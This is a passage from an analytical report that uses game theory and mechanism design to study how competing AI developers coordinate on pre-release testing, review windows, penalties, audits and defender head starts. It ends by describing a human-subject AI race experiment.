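Suppose that both developers test when their estimate is above some cutoff *k*, and consider a developer whose estimate is exactly *k*. Before looking at its evidence it had no reason to expect one value of *r* more than another, so its rival's estimate is as likely to be above its own as below. It therefore gives even odds that the rival will test. Testing pays 2 on average and shipping pays 3 − *k*. A developer at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two, so

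*k* = 1.

Two chains of reasoning, one from each end, rule out every other plan. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. A developer with an estimate above 3 tests whatever its rival does. A developer with an estimate of 2.9 thinks there is a 24 percent chance that its rival's estimate is above 3. It tests too, because it needs only a 2.5 percent chance that the rival will test. The same argument applies to every developer with an estimate above about 2.78. Once everyone has worked that out, it applies to those above 2.60, then 2.44, and so on. From the other end, developers below −1 ship, so those below −0.78 ship, then those below −0.60. The two chains meet at 1, and they still do when the errors are smaller, though the steps are then shorter and more numerous.

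At *r* = 0, joint testing is therefore an equilibrium under common knowledge but not under slight noise. Both developers may be almost sure that *r* is close to 0, and both would get 4 by testing together, yet each ships and gets 3. The same loss occurs for every *r* between −1 and 1.

Van Damme and Carlsson prove the result for two-player games with two actions in general. As the noise vanishes, only the *risk-dominant* equilibrium remains. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action is best against a rival that is equally likely to choose either action. Morris and Shin (2000) point out in *Global Games*, a survey of the theory, that players can reach this equilibrium without reasoning through dozens of steps. They can estimate *r*, treat every possible share of rivals testing as equally likely, and choose the action that does best on average, which a company could plausibly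 do.

With more than two developers, the cutoff depends on how a tester's earnings vary with the number of rivals that test. If a tester earns 4 multiplied by the fraction of its rivals that test, the cutoff stays at 1. If it earns 4 only when all its rivals test, the marginal developer among *n* has a 1/*n* chance of having the lowest estimate, and the cutoff becomes 3 − 4/*n*, or 2.2 for five developers.

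The coin-toss rule can also be applied to the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from an earlier section. Against a rival who tosses a coin, safe play earns 32.2 on average, and unsafe play earns 94.8 multiplied by the probability of avoiding disaster. Safe play is therefore better only when the probability of disaster is above 0.66, although both players playing safe is already an equilibrium at about 0.515. So if players had slightly different private estimates of the risk, and could only be always safe or always unsafe, the risk would have to be well above 0.515 before they chose to be safe.

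Doubt can also favour restraint. In the earlier example of Choi and colleagues' model with independent risks, a firm that thought its rival equally likely to deploy or wait would itself wait. The coin-toss rule therefore supports their assumption, in that example, that firms reach the better equilibrium.

The global-games argument requires some chance, however remote, of a developer that would ship or test regardless of what its rival does. If everyone knew that *r* could never fall below −1, the lower chain of reasoning could not start, and joint testing would remain an equilibrium at *r* = 0. Standard proofs also require that testing become more attractive when a rival tests. This condition fails in the cases where Choi and colleagues' firms free-ride, because a firm in those cases gains most from waiting when its rival deploys. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* examines such games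 and cites experiments that support the basic approach.

### Adding a window and a penalty

Suppose that an agreement sets a review window of *w* weeks. A developer that tests and observes the window loses 0.1 for each week, and a developer that ships early pays a penalty *f*. At even odds, testing now pays 2 − 0.1*w* and shipping pays 3 − *r* − *f*. The cutoff becomes

*r* = 1 + 0.1*w* − *f*.

| Window (weeks) | Penalty | Developers test if *r* is above | Joint testing possible under common knowledge if *r* is above |
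|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Suppose two developers have *r* = 1.5. With no agreement, both test. A ten-week window without a penalty raises the cutoff to 2, and both ship, although the agreement was meant to increase testing. Under common knowledge they could have kept testing, because 4 − 1 is still more than 1.5. The window increases the loss from being the only one to comply, and a developer that is unsure of its rival takes that loss into account.

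A penalty of 1 returns the cutoff to its original value, and each week added to the window requires another 0.1. An agreement with weak penalties can therefore support only a short window. Here *f* is the expected penalty, so if inspectors catch one early release in four, the fine must be 4 for *f* to be 1.

These numbers are invented, and the game simplifies what a window does. *w* should count only the weeks beyond those a developer would have spent testing anyway. The game also leaves out the option of waiting through the window without testing. A penalty for early release would not apply to a developer that did this, so the penalty would have to cover missing tests too.

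### The electronic-mail game

Talking to each other may not remove developers' doubts, because even many confirmations can fall short of common knowledge. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which two players face one of two possible coordination games, and only one player learns which. The version here uses the numbers from the testing game.

Suppose that *r* is either 0 or −2, with equal probability, and that only developer A finds out which. If *r* is 0, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's computer. B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when a message is lost.

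If *r* is −2, A ships. If B receives nothing, it is 91 percent sure that *r* is −2, so it ships too. Suppose A knows that *r* is 0 but has had no confirmation. Either its own message got lost or B's reply did. The first is slightly more likely, at 53 percent, because B could reply only if the message arrived. A therefore sees at most a 47 percent chance that B will test, and it needs 75 percent to test itself, so it ships. B is in the same position if it has confirmed A's first message and heard nothing more, because A ships if the confirmation got lost. The argument repeats at every step, so both developers ship even after a hundred messages.

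By then, A knows that B knows that A knows, through dozens of levels, that joint testing would benefit them both. But each developer is always unsure whether the last message arrived. A developer ships if it received no message, which makes shipping the better choice after one message, then after two, and so on. This argument depends on a developer needing more than a 47 percent chance that its rival will test before it will test too. If *r* were a little above 1 instead of 0, the argument would fail and joint testing could survive, so the threshold for *r* is close to the one from the global game.

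Rubinstein's model uses automatic replies, which real companies don't rely on for their correspondence. But *Faulty Communication* finds that his conclusion also holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly in groups but never all together. A round of meetings between pairs of AI companies may therefore achieve less than a single meeting of all of them.

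### Belief that is common enough

Coordination would hardly ever happen if it required literal common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, show that a weaker condition, *common p-belief*, is often enough. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone assigns it a probability of at least *p*, everyone assigns a probability of at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on without end.

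Morris and Shin explain how this preserves an equilibrium. Suppose each player has an action that is best for it whenever it believes, with probability at least *p*, that the others will take theirs. If the payoffs are common *p*-belief, there is an equilibrium in which the players take these actions, because each believes with probability at least *p* that the others will.

In the testing game, the required probability is (3 − *r*)/4. Joint testing therefore survives if the payoffs are common 0.75-belief at *r* = 0, common 0.5-belief at *r* = 1, or common 0.25-belief at *r* = 2. With a window of *w* weeks and a penalty *f*, the requirement becomes (3 + 0.1*w* − *f* − *r*)/4. At *r* = 0, a ten-week window without a penalty raises it from 0.75 to 1, so any doubt about the rival would be a reason to ship.

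The e-mail exchange never satisfies the condition, because one of the developers is always at most 47 percent sure that the latest message got through. Changing who sends the messages can fix this. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator that informs both players symmetrically. Suppose an auditor sends the same report to both developers, each copy has an independent 10 percent chance of being lost, and nobody confirms receipt. A developer that receives the report is 90 percent sure that its rival has it too, which is above the required 75 percent, so both can test. The arrangement works at *r* = 0 as long as no more than a quarter of the reports are lost.

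### The trouble with a single prediction

The cutoff at *r* = 1 depends on the kind of doubt that the modeller adds. An action is *rationalizable* if a player could justify it by some chain of reasonable beliefs about what others will do. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, show that when a player has several rationalizable actions, a suitable small change to the player's beliefs can make any one of them the only rationalizable choice.

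At *r* = 0, both testing and shipping are rationalizable. Suppose developer A is certain that *r* is 0, certain that B is certain of it, and so on through 99 levels, but the imagined developer at the hundredth level thinks *r* is 4. That developer tests whatever its rival does. A developer that expects to face it also tests, because testing against a tester gives a payoff of 4 and shipping gives 3. The same reasoning applies at every level back to A, so A tests. If the imagined developer instead thinks *r* is −2, the same reasoning leads A to ship. Telling the two versions of A apart would require asking about a hundred levels of belief, and no company has beliefs that definite about anything so remote.

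Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a prediction is robust to small errors about beliefs only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy. In the testing game, the only robust predictions are shipping at values below −1 and testing at values above 3. Between those values, a theory that predicts one outcome relies on assumptions about beliefs that nobody can check.

The global game avoids this only by making a different fact common knowledge, namely how the errors in the developers' estimates of *r* are distributed. If developers share a prior and extreme cases are rare, there is an argument for the cutoff at 1. Morris and Shin report a theorem of Kajii and Morris which implies that an equilibrium survives every rare doubt of this kind if each developer's action is its best choice whenever the other is at least 50% likely to play its part. Joint shipping meets this condition when *r* is at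 most 1, and joint testing when *r* is at least 1. The theorem doesn't cover the chain that made A test at *r* = 0, because no shared prior with rare extremes could produce the beliefs in that chain.

Other changes to the doubts move the result in various directions:

- Developers really choose how long to test, and may have more than two options. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that a single outcome still remains as the noise vanishes, but which one it is can depend on fine details of the noise.
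- Players may not know how accurate their own information is. In *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023), the cutoff can become as high as one likes if the players allow for sufficiently poor accuracy. If this carries over to the testing game, developers that distrust their own estimates would test less.
- Players may start from different priors and know it. Kuhle (2013), in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, finds that substantial disagreement produces a single equilibrium, while with slight disagreement the number of equilibria depends on how precise the private signals are relative to the priors.
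- Players may pass their estimates to one another over unreliable channels. *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (2015) proves that a unique cutoff exists for some levels of noise and leaves the full range as an open problem.

Penta (2013) thinks that Weinstein and Yildiz's test is often too demanding because it in effect drops every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs at once. Some facts may be safe to keep. For instance, if everyone knows that no developer could have *r* above 3, no chain can start from a developer that tests regardless. Penta works out which predictions survive when a modeller relaxes only the doubtful assumptions. Applying this approach to a review agreement would mean asking which facts about the companies are beyond dispute, and there may be few.

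### Rules that work whatever developers believe

If predictions are this sensitive to beliefs, a sensible designer would look for rules that do not depend on those beliefs. Economists call this the *Wilson doctrine*, after Robert Wilson. He praised the double auction, in which buyers and sellers both submit prices, because its rules do not depend on traders' common knowledge about each other's probability estimates.

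In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) argue that the theory of designing rules assumes too much common knowledge among the players and the planner. They look for rules that work whatever the players believe about each other's types. An *ex post* rule is one that each player wants to follow whatever the other players' types are, provided that the others follow it too. Bergemann and Morris show that a planner that wants a rule to work under all beliefs can do no better than an ex post rule if, for example, it has one definite outcome in mind for each combination of types, or if it can use money payments without restriction. If the payments have to balance, another rule may do better.

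In the testing game, the price of relying less on beliefs is a larger penalty. Suppose that the window is ten weeks and that no developer has *r* below −2. To make even the most tempted developer test, the penalty must be at least:

| What the developer expects its rival to do | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| Certainly test | 2 |
| Test or ship with even odds | 4 |
| Certainly ship | 6 |

With a penalty of 2, the agreement is an ex post rule, meaning that it is an equilibrium for all developers to test whatever they believe about each other's *r*. But when their *r* is known to be low, shipping is also an equilibrium, so the agreement still depends on developers expecting each other to comply. With a penalty above 6, a developer tests even if it is sure its rival will not, so beliefs do not matter.

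A designer could reach that point with a smaller fine by giving the money to a developer that tested while its rival shipped. A fine of 3 would then be enough, because it would make shipping worse and lone testing better. In either case, the designer has to know something about payoffs, including how low *r* can go and how much a developer loses from a week of delay. Tying the length of the window to test results, instead of fixing it in advance, would reduce how much the designer has to guess.

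### What reports and audits can make public

An agreement can publish the length of the window, the penalty, the date each developer handed over its model and the results of an agreed set of tests, which makes them common knowledge. It cannot make a developer's effort common knowledge without inspectors on site, and *r* also depends on private matters such as how much the company needs the revenue.

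Developers could tell each other their estimates of *r*, but these statements may not be credible. Morris and Shin discuss work by Baliga and Morris on this kind of talk. If a player benefits when the other takes the risky action, regardless of its own plans, it will want to encourage that action, so the players cannot rely on honest announcements to reach the best outcome. A developer that intends to ship would probably like its rival to spend two months testing, so it has a reason to exaggerate its worries about failure.

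A public report by an outside auditor avoids that problem and has an unusually strong effect, because each developer that reads it knows its rival has read it too. Suppose the typical error is 0.1 for each developer's own estimate of *r* and 0.5 for the public report. The report then adds almost no information to a developer's own estimate. But Morris and Shin's formulas imply that, in the testing game, a report that puts *r* at 1.5 lowers the cutoff from 1 to about 0.6, and one that puts *r* at 0.5 raises it to about 1.4. A report that puts *r* near 1 has about 23 times the influence that its information alone would justify. Morris and Shin call this the *publicity multiplier*.

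Advertising provides some evidence for this kind of effect. Morris and Shin cite a study by Chwe of the Super Bowl, where advertisements cost more per viewer than in smaller broadcasts. The advertisers that pay the premium tend to sell things that people want more if others buy them too, such as a type of computer or a brand of beer. Battery makers have less reason to care whether viewers know what other viewers saw.

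A sufficiently accurate report also restores joint testing as a second equilibrium. With the same private errors, a report that puts *r* at 0 does this if its typical error is below about 0.19. The report can be less accurate than the developers' own estimates, by up to about a factor of two. Joint testing would not be certain, since joint shipping remains an equilibrium, but the developers would have something to coordinate on. However, in Kuhle's model, a sufficiently precise public signal can leave a single equilibrium instead of several.

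A shared audit therefore has to be accurate as well as public, and accuracy takes time. Axios reports in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that some outside testers get far less time than before to study models ahead of release, while computing costs rise and capabilities become harder to measure. A hurried report could still move the cutoff a long way, because every developer would know that its rivals had read it too. If the report wrongly suggested that failure would do little damage, the cutoff would move in the wrong direction.

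## Models that give a length for the review window

A short formula can give the review window in weeks from the speed of testing and the cost of delay. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose that a new AI model would cause a disaster with probability *p* if its developer released it today. Each week of testing removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains, so after *w* weeks the risk is *pe*^(−*dw*), where *d* measures the speed of testing. A disaster costs society *L* and a week of delay costs *c*. The total expected cost is

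*pLe*^(−*dw*) + *cw*.

Another week of testing is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than *c*. It stops being worthwhile at

*w* = (1/*d*) ln(*dpL*/*c*),

or immediately if *dpL* is less than *c*.

Let *d* = 0.25, so that a week of testing removes about 22 percent of the remaining risk. If we measure costs in weeks of delay, *c* = 1, and we set *L* = 1,000. A careless developer, whose model starts with a risk of 8 percent, should test for 12.0 weeks, and a careful one, whose model starts at 2 percent, should test for 6.4 weeks. Both then release with a remaining risk of 0.4 percent. If the two kinds are equally common and the regulator can't tell them apart, the average starting risk is 5 percent and the best single window is 10.1 weeks.

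| Assumption changed | Best single window (weeks) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.1 |
| Testing half as fast | 14.7 |
| Testing twice as fast | 6.4 |
| Loss ten times as large | 19.3 |
| Delay twice as costly | 7.3 |

Slower testing lengthens the best window only up to a point. At *d* = 0.05 the best window is 18.3 weeks, but at *d* = 0.02 it is zero, because testing is then too slow to justify the delay. A tenfold difference in the estimated loss changes the best window by only nine weeks.

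That last result depends on the shape of the testing curve. Testers may find the easy faults first and then slow down. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes that accident costs fall as a power of the amount of safety-training data, in line with machine-learning scaling laws. If testing followed a similar curve, with a remaining risk of *p*/(1 + *dw*), the best single window would again be 10.1 weeks at the original loss. With a loss ten times as large, it would be 40.7 weeks instead of 19.3. After one week of testing, the original curve leaves 78 percent of the risk and this one leaves 80 percent, so a regulator could hardly tell from early results which curve applied.

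In this example, the average expected cost is 50 with no testing, 14.1 with a single window for all developers, and 13.2 with separate windows for careful and careless developers. Not knowing which type a developer is therefore adds only 0.9 to the expected cost. But this comparison treats each developer's starting risk as fixed, and a window may change it.

### How a window can crowd out safety work

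Now suppose developers bear the whole cost of delay but only a fifth of the loss from a disaster. If they choose how long to test, careless developers test for 5.5 weeks and careful ones don't test at all. Both release with a 2 percent risk of disaster, five times the best level.

Developers test too little here because they bear different shares of the two costs. The formula depends only on the ratio of *L* to *c*, so a developer that bore the same share of each, such as a fifth, would choose the right window. Choi and colleagues find a similar condition for a firm with no competitors. The firm releases at the socially optimal time if and only if the harm to others divided by the firm's liability equals the benefit to consumers divided by the firm's profit. A first-mover advantage would break this equality by raising the firm's own cost of delay.

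A mandatory window corrects the shortage of testing but weakens the incentive to do safety work beforehand. Suppose a careless developer could lower its starting risk from 8 to 2 percent, at a cost equal to two weeks of delay. If it would release immediately without a window, the work saves it 12 in expected liability, so it does the work. With a 10.1-week window, testing would remove 92 percent of that risk anyway, so the work saves only 0.96 and the developer skips it.

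If every developer reasons like this, they will all be careless when the review window starts. A regulator that realises this will set a 12.0-week window, which cuts the value of earlier work to 5 percent.

The incentive returns if earlier work shortens the window. A developer that cuts its starting risk to 2 percent then waits 6.4 weeks instead of 12.0, saving 5.5 weeks. Society saves the same amount, because the risk remaining at release is the same either way. A developer that bears the whole cost of delay will therefore do the work whenever it costs less than it is worth to society.

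Other models give different answers on whether safety rules reduce private effort. In the earlier extension of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, an enforced minimum led strong developers to exceed it. Competition causes that extra effort, whereas crowding out occurs because testers repeat work that the developer could have done itself.

Tsoy studies a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, each of which can add its own safety training. A minimum safety level raises investment in this market, but a strict one lowers profits and may drive the supplier out. Tsoy reports that Laufer and colleagues, using an earlier model with one supplier and one firm, found that weak regulation could lower investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of costs and bargaining. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday failures, such as bad advice from a chatbot,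 but not catastrophes.

### When regulators cannot see what developers believe

A developer may do too little testing because it thinks the danger is small. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask what a regulator should do when it cannot observe that belief.

In one model, a single developer sells an AI system over two periods. In the first, the developer can release the system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second, the developer can sell to everyone or withdraw the system. Most of the harm falls on people other than the users, and it grows with the number of users. The developer is at least as optimistic about this harm as society is.

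For example, suppose that each user gains 1 in each period, and society thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the system is harmful, in which case each user causes harm of 10 to others. Expected harm is 3 per user, so each test user produces an expected net loss of 2. But if the test shows that the system is harmless, everyone can use it in the second period. Suppose also that a test on a quarter of the population is sure to reveal whether the system is harmful, and that a smaller test, a fraction *f* of that size, reveals this with probability √*f*. If the two periods count equally, the best test covers about 12 percent of the population.

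A policy could make the developer pay for all the harm its system causes. A developer that shares society's beliefs will then choose the 12 percent test. A developer that puts the chance of harm at 20 percent will test on 25 percent of the population. One that puts it at 5 percent expects to pay only 0.5 per user, so it releases to everyone at once. Liability fails in the last two cases even though the developer is honest and will have to pay in full.

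Alternatively, the regulator could tax expected harm in advance and adjust the tax for the developer's optimism. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works if everyone knows what the developer believes. If the regulator has to ask, the developer will pretend to be more pessimistic than it is, because that would lower its tax.

They recommend a rule with two stages:

1. If the expected benefits of release exceed the expected costs, including harm to others, the regulator allows it at once. Otherwise, it sets a maximum number of test users, calculated from its own beliefs.
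2. After the test, the regulator looks at the results and either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

The regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe, because they all want to test on at least as many users as the rule allows and so go up to the limit, which is 12 percent of the population in the example. The rule also works when developers cannot pay for a large disaster, a case in which liability fails even if the developer and society agree about the risk.

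The November 2023 version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles 2023), found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough to reach the best outcome, but that mandatory testing combined with liability came close when testing was cheap. In the 2026 version, testing followed by approval is enough without liability. Because the conclusion changed, a regulator should be cautious about relying on either version to decide whether an agreement needs liability.

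The rule's main limitation for a review window is that it sets the number of users, while the length of the test period is fixed. Guerreiro and colleagues also say their test is meant to produce information that neither side has, not to sort careful developers from careless ones. In their model, the developer can't hide how well it ran the test.

### When careful developers can prove it

Suppose the regulator in the first example lets developers choose between two review windows. A developer that declares itself careful gets 6.4 weeks, and any other gets 12.0 weeks. Developers still bear a fifth of the loss from a disaster, which is 200.

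A careless developer that tells the truth bears 12.0 in delay and 0.8 in expected liability, a total of 12.8. If it claims to be careful, it bears 6.4 in delay and 3.2 in liability, a total of 9.6. It therefore gains 3.1 by lying, and the regulator learns nothing from the declaration. The careless developer would tell the truth if it bore at least 46 percent of the loss. Liability well short of full is enough because the regulator has already fixed both windows, and the developer only has to choose the right one.

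A careful developer might instead prove what safety work it has done. If proving this is easy, careful developers will do so, and the regulator can assume that any developer that offers no proof is careless. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) relies on a similar argument when it predicts that disclosure with third-party verification will produce a "race to the top" that benefits responsible companies.

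Providing proof may be a burden, however, because a company has to give outsiders staff time and access to trade secrets. If all the other developers are silent, the regulator gives silent developers the 10.1-week window, and a careful developer gains 3.2 by proving its work. If the other careful developers all provide proof, the regulator gives silent developers 12.0 weeks, and the gain rises to 4.9. When the burden is between 3.2 and 4.9, a careful developer will provide proof only if it expects the others to, so disclosure has two equilibria, like the testing game.

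*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends legal protection for researchers who test in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Developers can make outside checks easier by offering much of this protection in contracts before any law requires it, giving testers explicit permission and promising not to retaliate.

Without direct proof, a careful developer needs a signal that a careless one would not find worth copying. A detailed safety report could work, and in the example it is convincing if faking it would cost a careless developer more than 3.1. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), which studies signals in general and not safety reports, shows that AI assistance can reduce the cost of a good-looking product more for a weak sender than for a strong one, which can lead to an equilibrium in which both send the same signal. If AI tools cut the cost of faking the safety report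 from 4 to 2, careless developers would fake it.

Requiring a deposit makes it harder for a careless developer to pass as careful. A developer that wants the short window would put up the deposit and lose it if its model caused a disaster. After 6.4 weeks of testing, the risk of disaster is 0.4 percent for a careful developer and 1.6 percent for a careless one. A deposit of 197, on top of the existing liability of 200, is enough to deter the careless developer from seeking the short window and costs the careful one only 0.8 on average. But few companies could afford a deposit worth nearly four years of delay.

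A smaller deposit would work if the developer lost it for failing a test. Suppose careful developers fail an independent test at the end of the short window 10 percent of the time, and careless ones fail it 40 percent of the time. A deposit of 7.9 then deters careless developers, and careful ones again lose 0.8 on average. The deposit can be 25 times smaller because developers fail tests much more often than they cause disasters.

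In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) work out when a regulator can use this kind of bet to keep unsafe providers out of a market without excluding safe ones. In their model, a provider pays a fee to enter and chooses from a menu of licences, each of which caps the provider's earnings based on evidence from an evaluation. If the fee is 10 and a licence allows earnings of up to 25 after a pass and nothing after a failure, a provider can expect to profit only if its AI system has more than a 40 percent chance of passing.

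They prove that a suitable menu exists if and only if the set of results that break the rule is closed and *convex*. Convexity means that a provider cannot satisfy the rule by combining two models that break it. A checklist of several tests often lacks this property. Suppose a rule allows at most 10 percent harmful answers on each of two tests. One model gives 15 percent on the first test and none on the second, and another does the reverse. Both break the rule, but a provider that sends half its requests to each model gets 7.5 percent on both tests and passes.

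The regulator could tighten the rule to exclude such mixtures, but that would also exclude some providers that comply honestly. Singh and colleagues assume that a provider's earnings don't depend on its rivals, so their result doesn't apply to developers in a race.

### What audits add

Audits are another way to catch false claims. Suppose an agency checks a share of the developers that claim to be careful, and makes any careless one it catches serve the full window and pay a fine. With a one-in-four chance of an audit, the fine has to be at least 9.4 to remove the gain from lying.

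The agency may not keep to that rate. Once developers stop lying, it has no reason to pay for audits, but without audits developers have reason to lie again. Suppose an audit costs the agency 0.5 and catching a false claim is worth 5 to it. In equilibrium, one claim in ten is false, which makes the agency indifferent between auditing and not auditing. With a fine of 9.4, it audits a quarter of claims, which makes a careless developer indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If the fine doubles, the agency audits only 14 percent of claims, and one claim in ten is still false.

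*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" in its own model of oversight. A larger penalty makes audits less frequent, and compliance depends only on the auditor's payoffs. The paper also cites laboratory experiments in which offenders respond to penalties more than this theory predicts. An agency can avoid the paradox by publishing an audit rate in advance and keeping to it, because a higher fine then makes lying less attractive without reducing audits.

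Several recent models of signalling and auditing in AI deal with other kinds of hidden information. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts models of military signalling to a state that wants to show it would not use powerful AI against another state's sovereignty, so the hidden information is the state's intentions. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor that checks whether a company has removed the influence of deleted data from its AI system. More intensive inspection costs more and catches more violations, but the auditor already knows the relevant facts about the model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) comes closer to review agreements, describing a case in which a company promises a level of safety spending and a regulator checks later, with a penalty for breaking the promise. The paper lists this case among the questions its simulation could address but does not work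 it out.

### Windows that give defenders a head start

Two papers from 2026 calculate windows for a different purpose, which is to give defenders time to fix security flaws before attackers can use a new AI model to exploit them. A powerful model can help software companies find and fix flaws, but it can also help attackers, so a developer can give it to defenders first and delay its public release. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. Mozilla reportedly used that access to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the public release.

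*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the choice of a review window as a game played in rounds. An AI lab first commits to a window, and then a defender and an attacker race over each vulnerability. The defender has to find the vulnerability, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually. The attacker has to find the vulnerability and build an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each side can attempt one step per round, and its chance of success at most steps depends on which AI model it has.

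A round is seven days. Landolt and colleagues set the speed at which users install patches from an industry report, which found that software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a flaw. They had no direct measurements of the chances of success, so they asked an AI model, GPT-5.1, to play five different security experts and estimate them from benchmark results and other documents. For a single vulnerability, their estimates imply these average times, leaving aside the attacker's option of working backwards from a patch:

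| Who has which model | Attacker builds an exploit (weeks) | Defender ships a patch (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the older Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Public release speeds up both the attacker and the defender, but it helps the attacker more because the defender has more steps to complete. Giving only the defender early access puts the defender ahead.

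The lab's best window for Mythos Preview is 12 rounds (84 days) with one vulnerability and 24 rounds (about 168 days) with two. With two vulnerabilities, the window reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 compared with immediate public release. The calculation becomes too large beyond three vulnerabilities, and Mozilla alone fixed 271, so the results don't show how long the window should be for a realistic number.

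The length also depends on the loss caused by delay, which Landolt and colleagues could not measure. They tried a range of values and found that the best window had an intermediate length in only part of that range. They then chose a value from that part, 0.05 per round, on a scale where a round of attacks on unpatched software does damage of 1. The model's intermediate window is therefore partly a result of that choice.

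The case for some head start is stronger than the case for any particular length. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated abilities at random in the case of one vulnerability, a head start was best in 95 percent of trials for Mythos Preview. The median window was 12 rounds, and the middle 80 percent of trials ranged from 9 to 15. For an earlier pair of models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, the median was 25 rounds and the range was 8 to 36. They say their model can be used to identify a useful strategy but not a precise duration.

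Their attacker cannot get a comparable model until the window ends. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops this assumption. An adversary might steal the model, build its own or use a foreign one, and a head start is useful only if defenders finish their protection before that happens and before public release. Let *b* be the rate at which protection arrives and *a* the rate at which the adversary finds a substitute. The chance that protection comes first, within a window of *w* weeks, is

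(*b*/(*a* + *b*)) × (1 − *e*^(−(*a* + *b*)*w*)).

The first part is the chance that protection would come first if the window never ended. The second is the chance that either event happens before the window closes. If protection takes ten weeks on average, so that *b* = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Adversary's rate *a* (per week) | 4-week window | 12-week window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
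| 0.05 | 30% | 56% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Extending the window from 4 to 12 weeks nearly doubles the chance of success against the slower adversary but adds only 5 percentage points against the faster one.

If success is worth *V* and each week of delay reduces the payoff by *c*, the best window is ln(*bV*/*c*)/(*a* + *b*), which has the same form as the formula for testing. With *V* = 50 and *c* = 1, it is 10.7 weeks against the slower adversary and 4.0 weeks against the faster one. A faster adversary makes the best window shorter because delay is less likely to achieve anything. Commey proves that the best window shrinks towards zero as the adversary gets faster, provided the head start is the only benefit and delay reduces the payoff.

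Even the slower attacker would have only a 30 percent chance of still lacking a substitute when the 24-week window in Landolt and colleagues' model closed.

Nobody has measured *a* or *b*. The nearest evidence Commey cites is a July 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the leading publicly downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If adversaries had to wait that long for a substitute, *a* would be between about 0.03 and 0.06 a week. But Commey warns that the gap between release dates is not the time a particular adversary needs. Commey's illustrative calculation gives a best window of 1.72 years, close to the model's two-year maximum, but Commey says this is not a recommendation.

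Commey suggests tying the window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems. A regulator could similarly end a review for faults in the AI model itself when the remaining risk falls to a set level, which is 0.4 percent in the first example. A careful developer would reach that level after 6.4 weeks and a careless one after 12.0. Developers would not have to declare which type they were, and earlier safety work would automatically shorten the review.

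Nobody can observe a 0.4 percent chance of disaster directly, so testers would have to estimate it from something they can count, such as the number of serious new faults they find each week. A developer could then shorten its review by making faults harder to find.

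## Experiments with people and language models

The models in the earlier sections assume that developers work out their best choices and expect their rivals to do the same. Researchers can test whether people behave this way by putting volunteers in a simplified race and paying them according to the result. In 2024 and 2025, researchers did this with a game about AI development, and an overlapping group later had language models play the same game. In both cases, the players could see how safe their rivals had been. For races in which players hide something, the best evidence comes from older economics experiments.

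### A race between two imaginary companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, each participant ran an imaginary company and raced against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. (The instructions said ten, by mistake.)

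The company with the most steps at the end won 100 units, and in a tie each got 50. Players also earned a small amount in each round:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe play therefore earned more in every round, whatever the rival did. At the end, however, the winner could lose all its earnings, with a probability equal to a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which it had played unsafe. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different pairs. At 60 percent, a winner that had played unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything. Both players faced this risk if they tied, while a loser kept its round earnings however often it had played unsafe.

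The paper calls this "private risk" because only the player who took the risk can suffer from it. The risk isn't private information, since both players saw each other's choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk after each round. The game therefore has no hidden safety effort. It also differs from the one-shot race models, in which a disaster hurts everyone, including careful developers.

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time. The main analysis covers 338 people. Participants got £2 for finishing and could earn up to £5 more. The prize for winning the race was worth £2.

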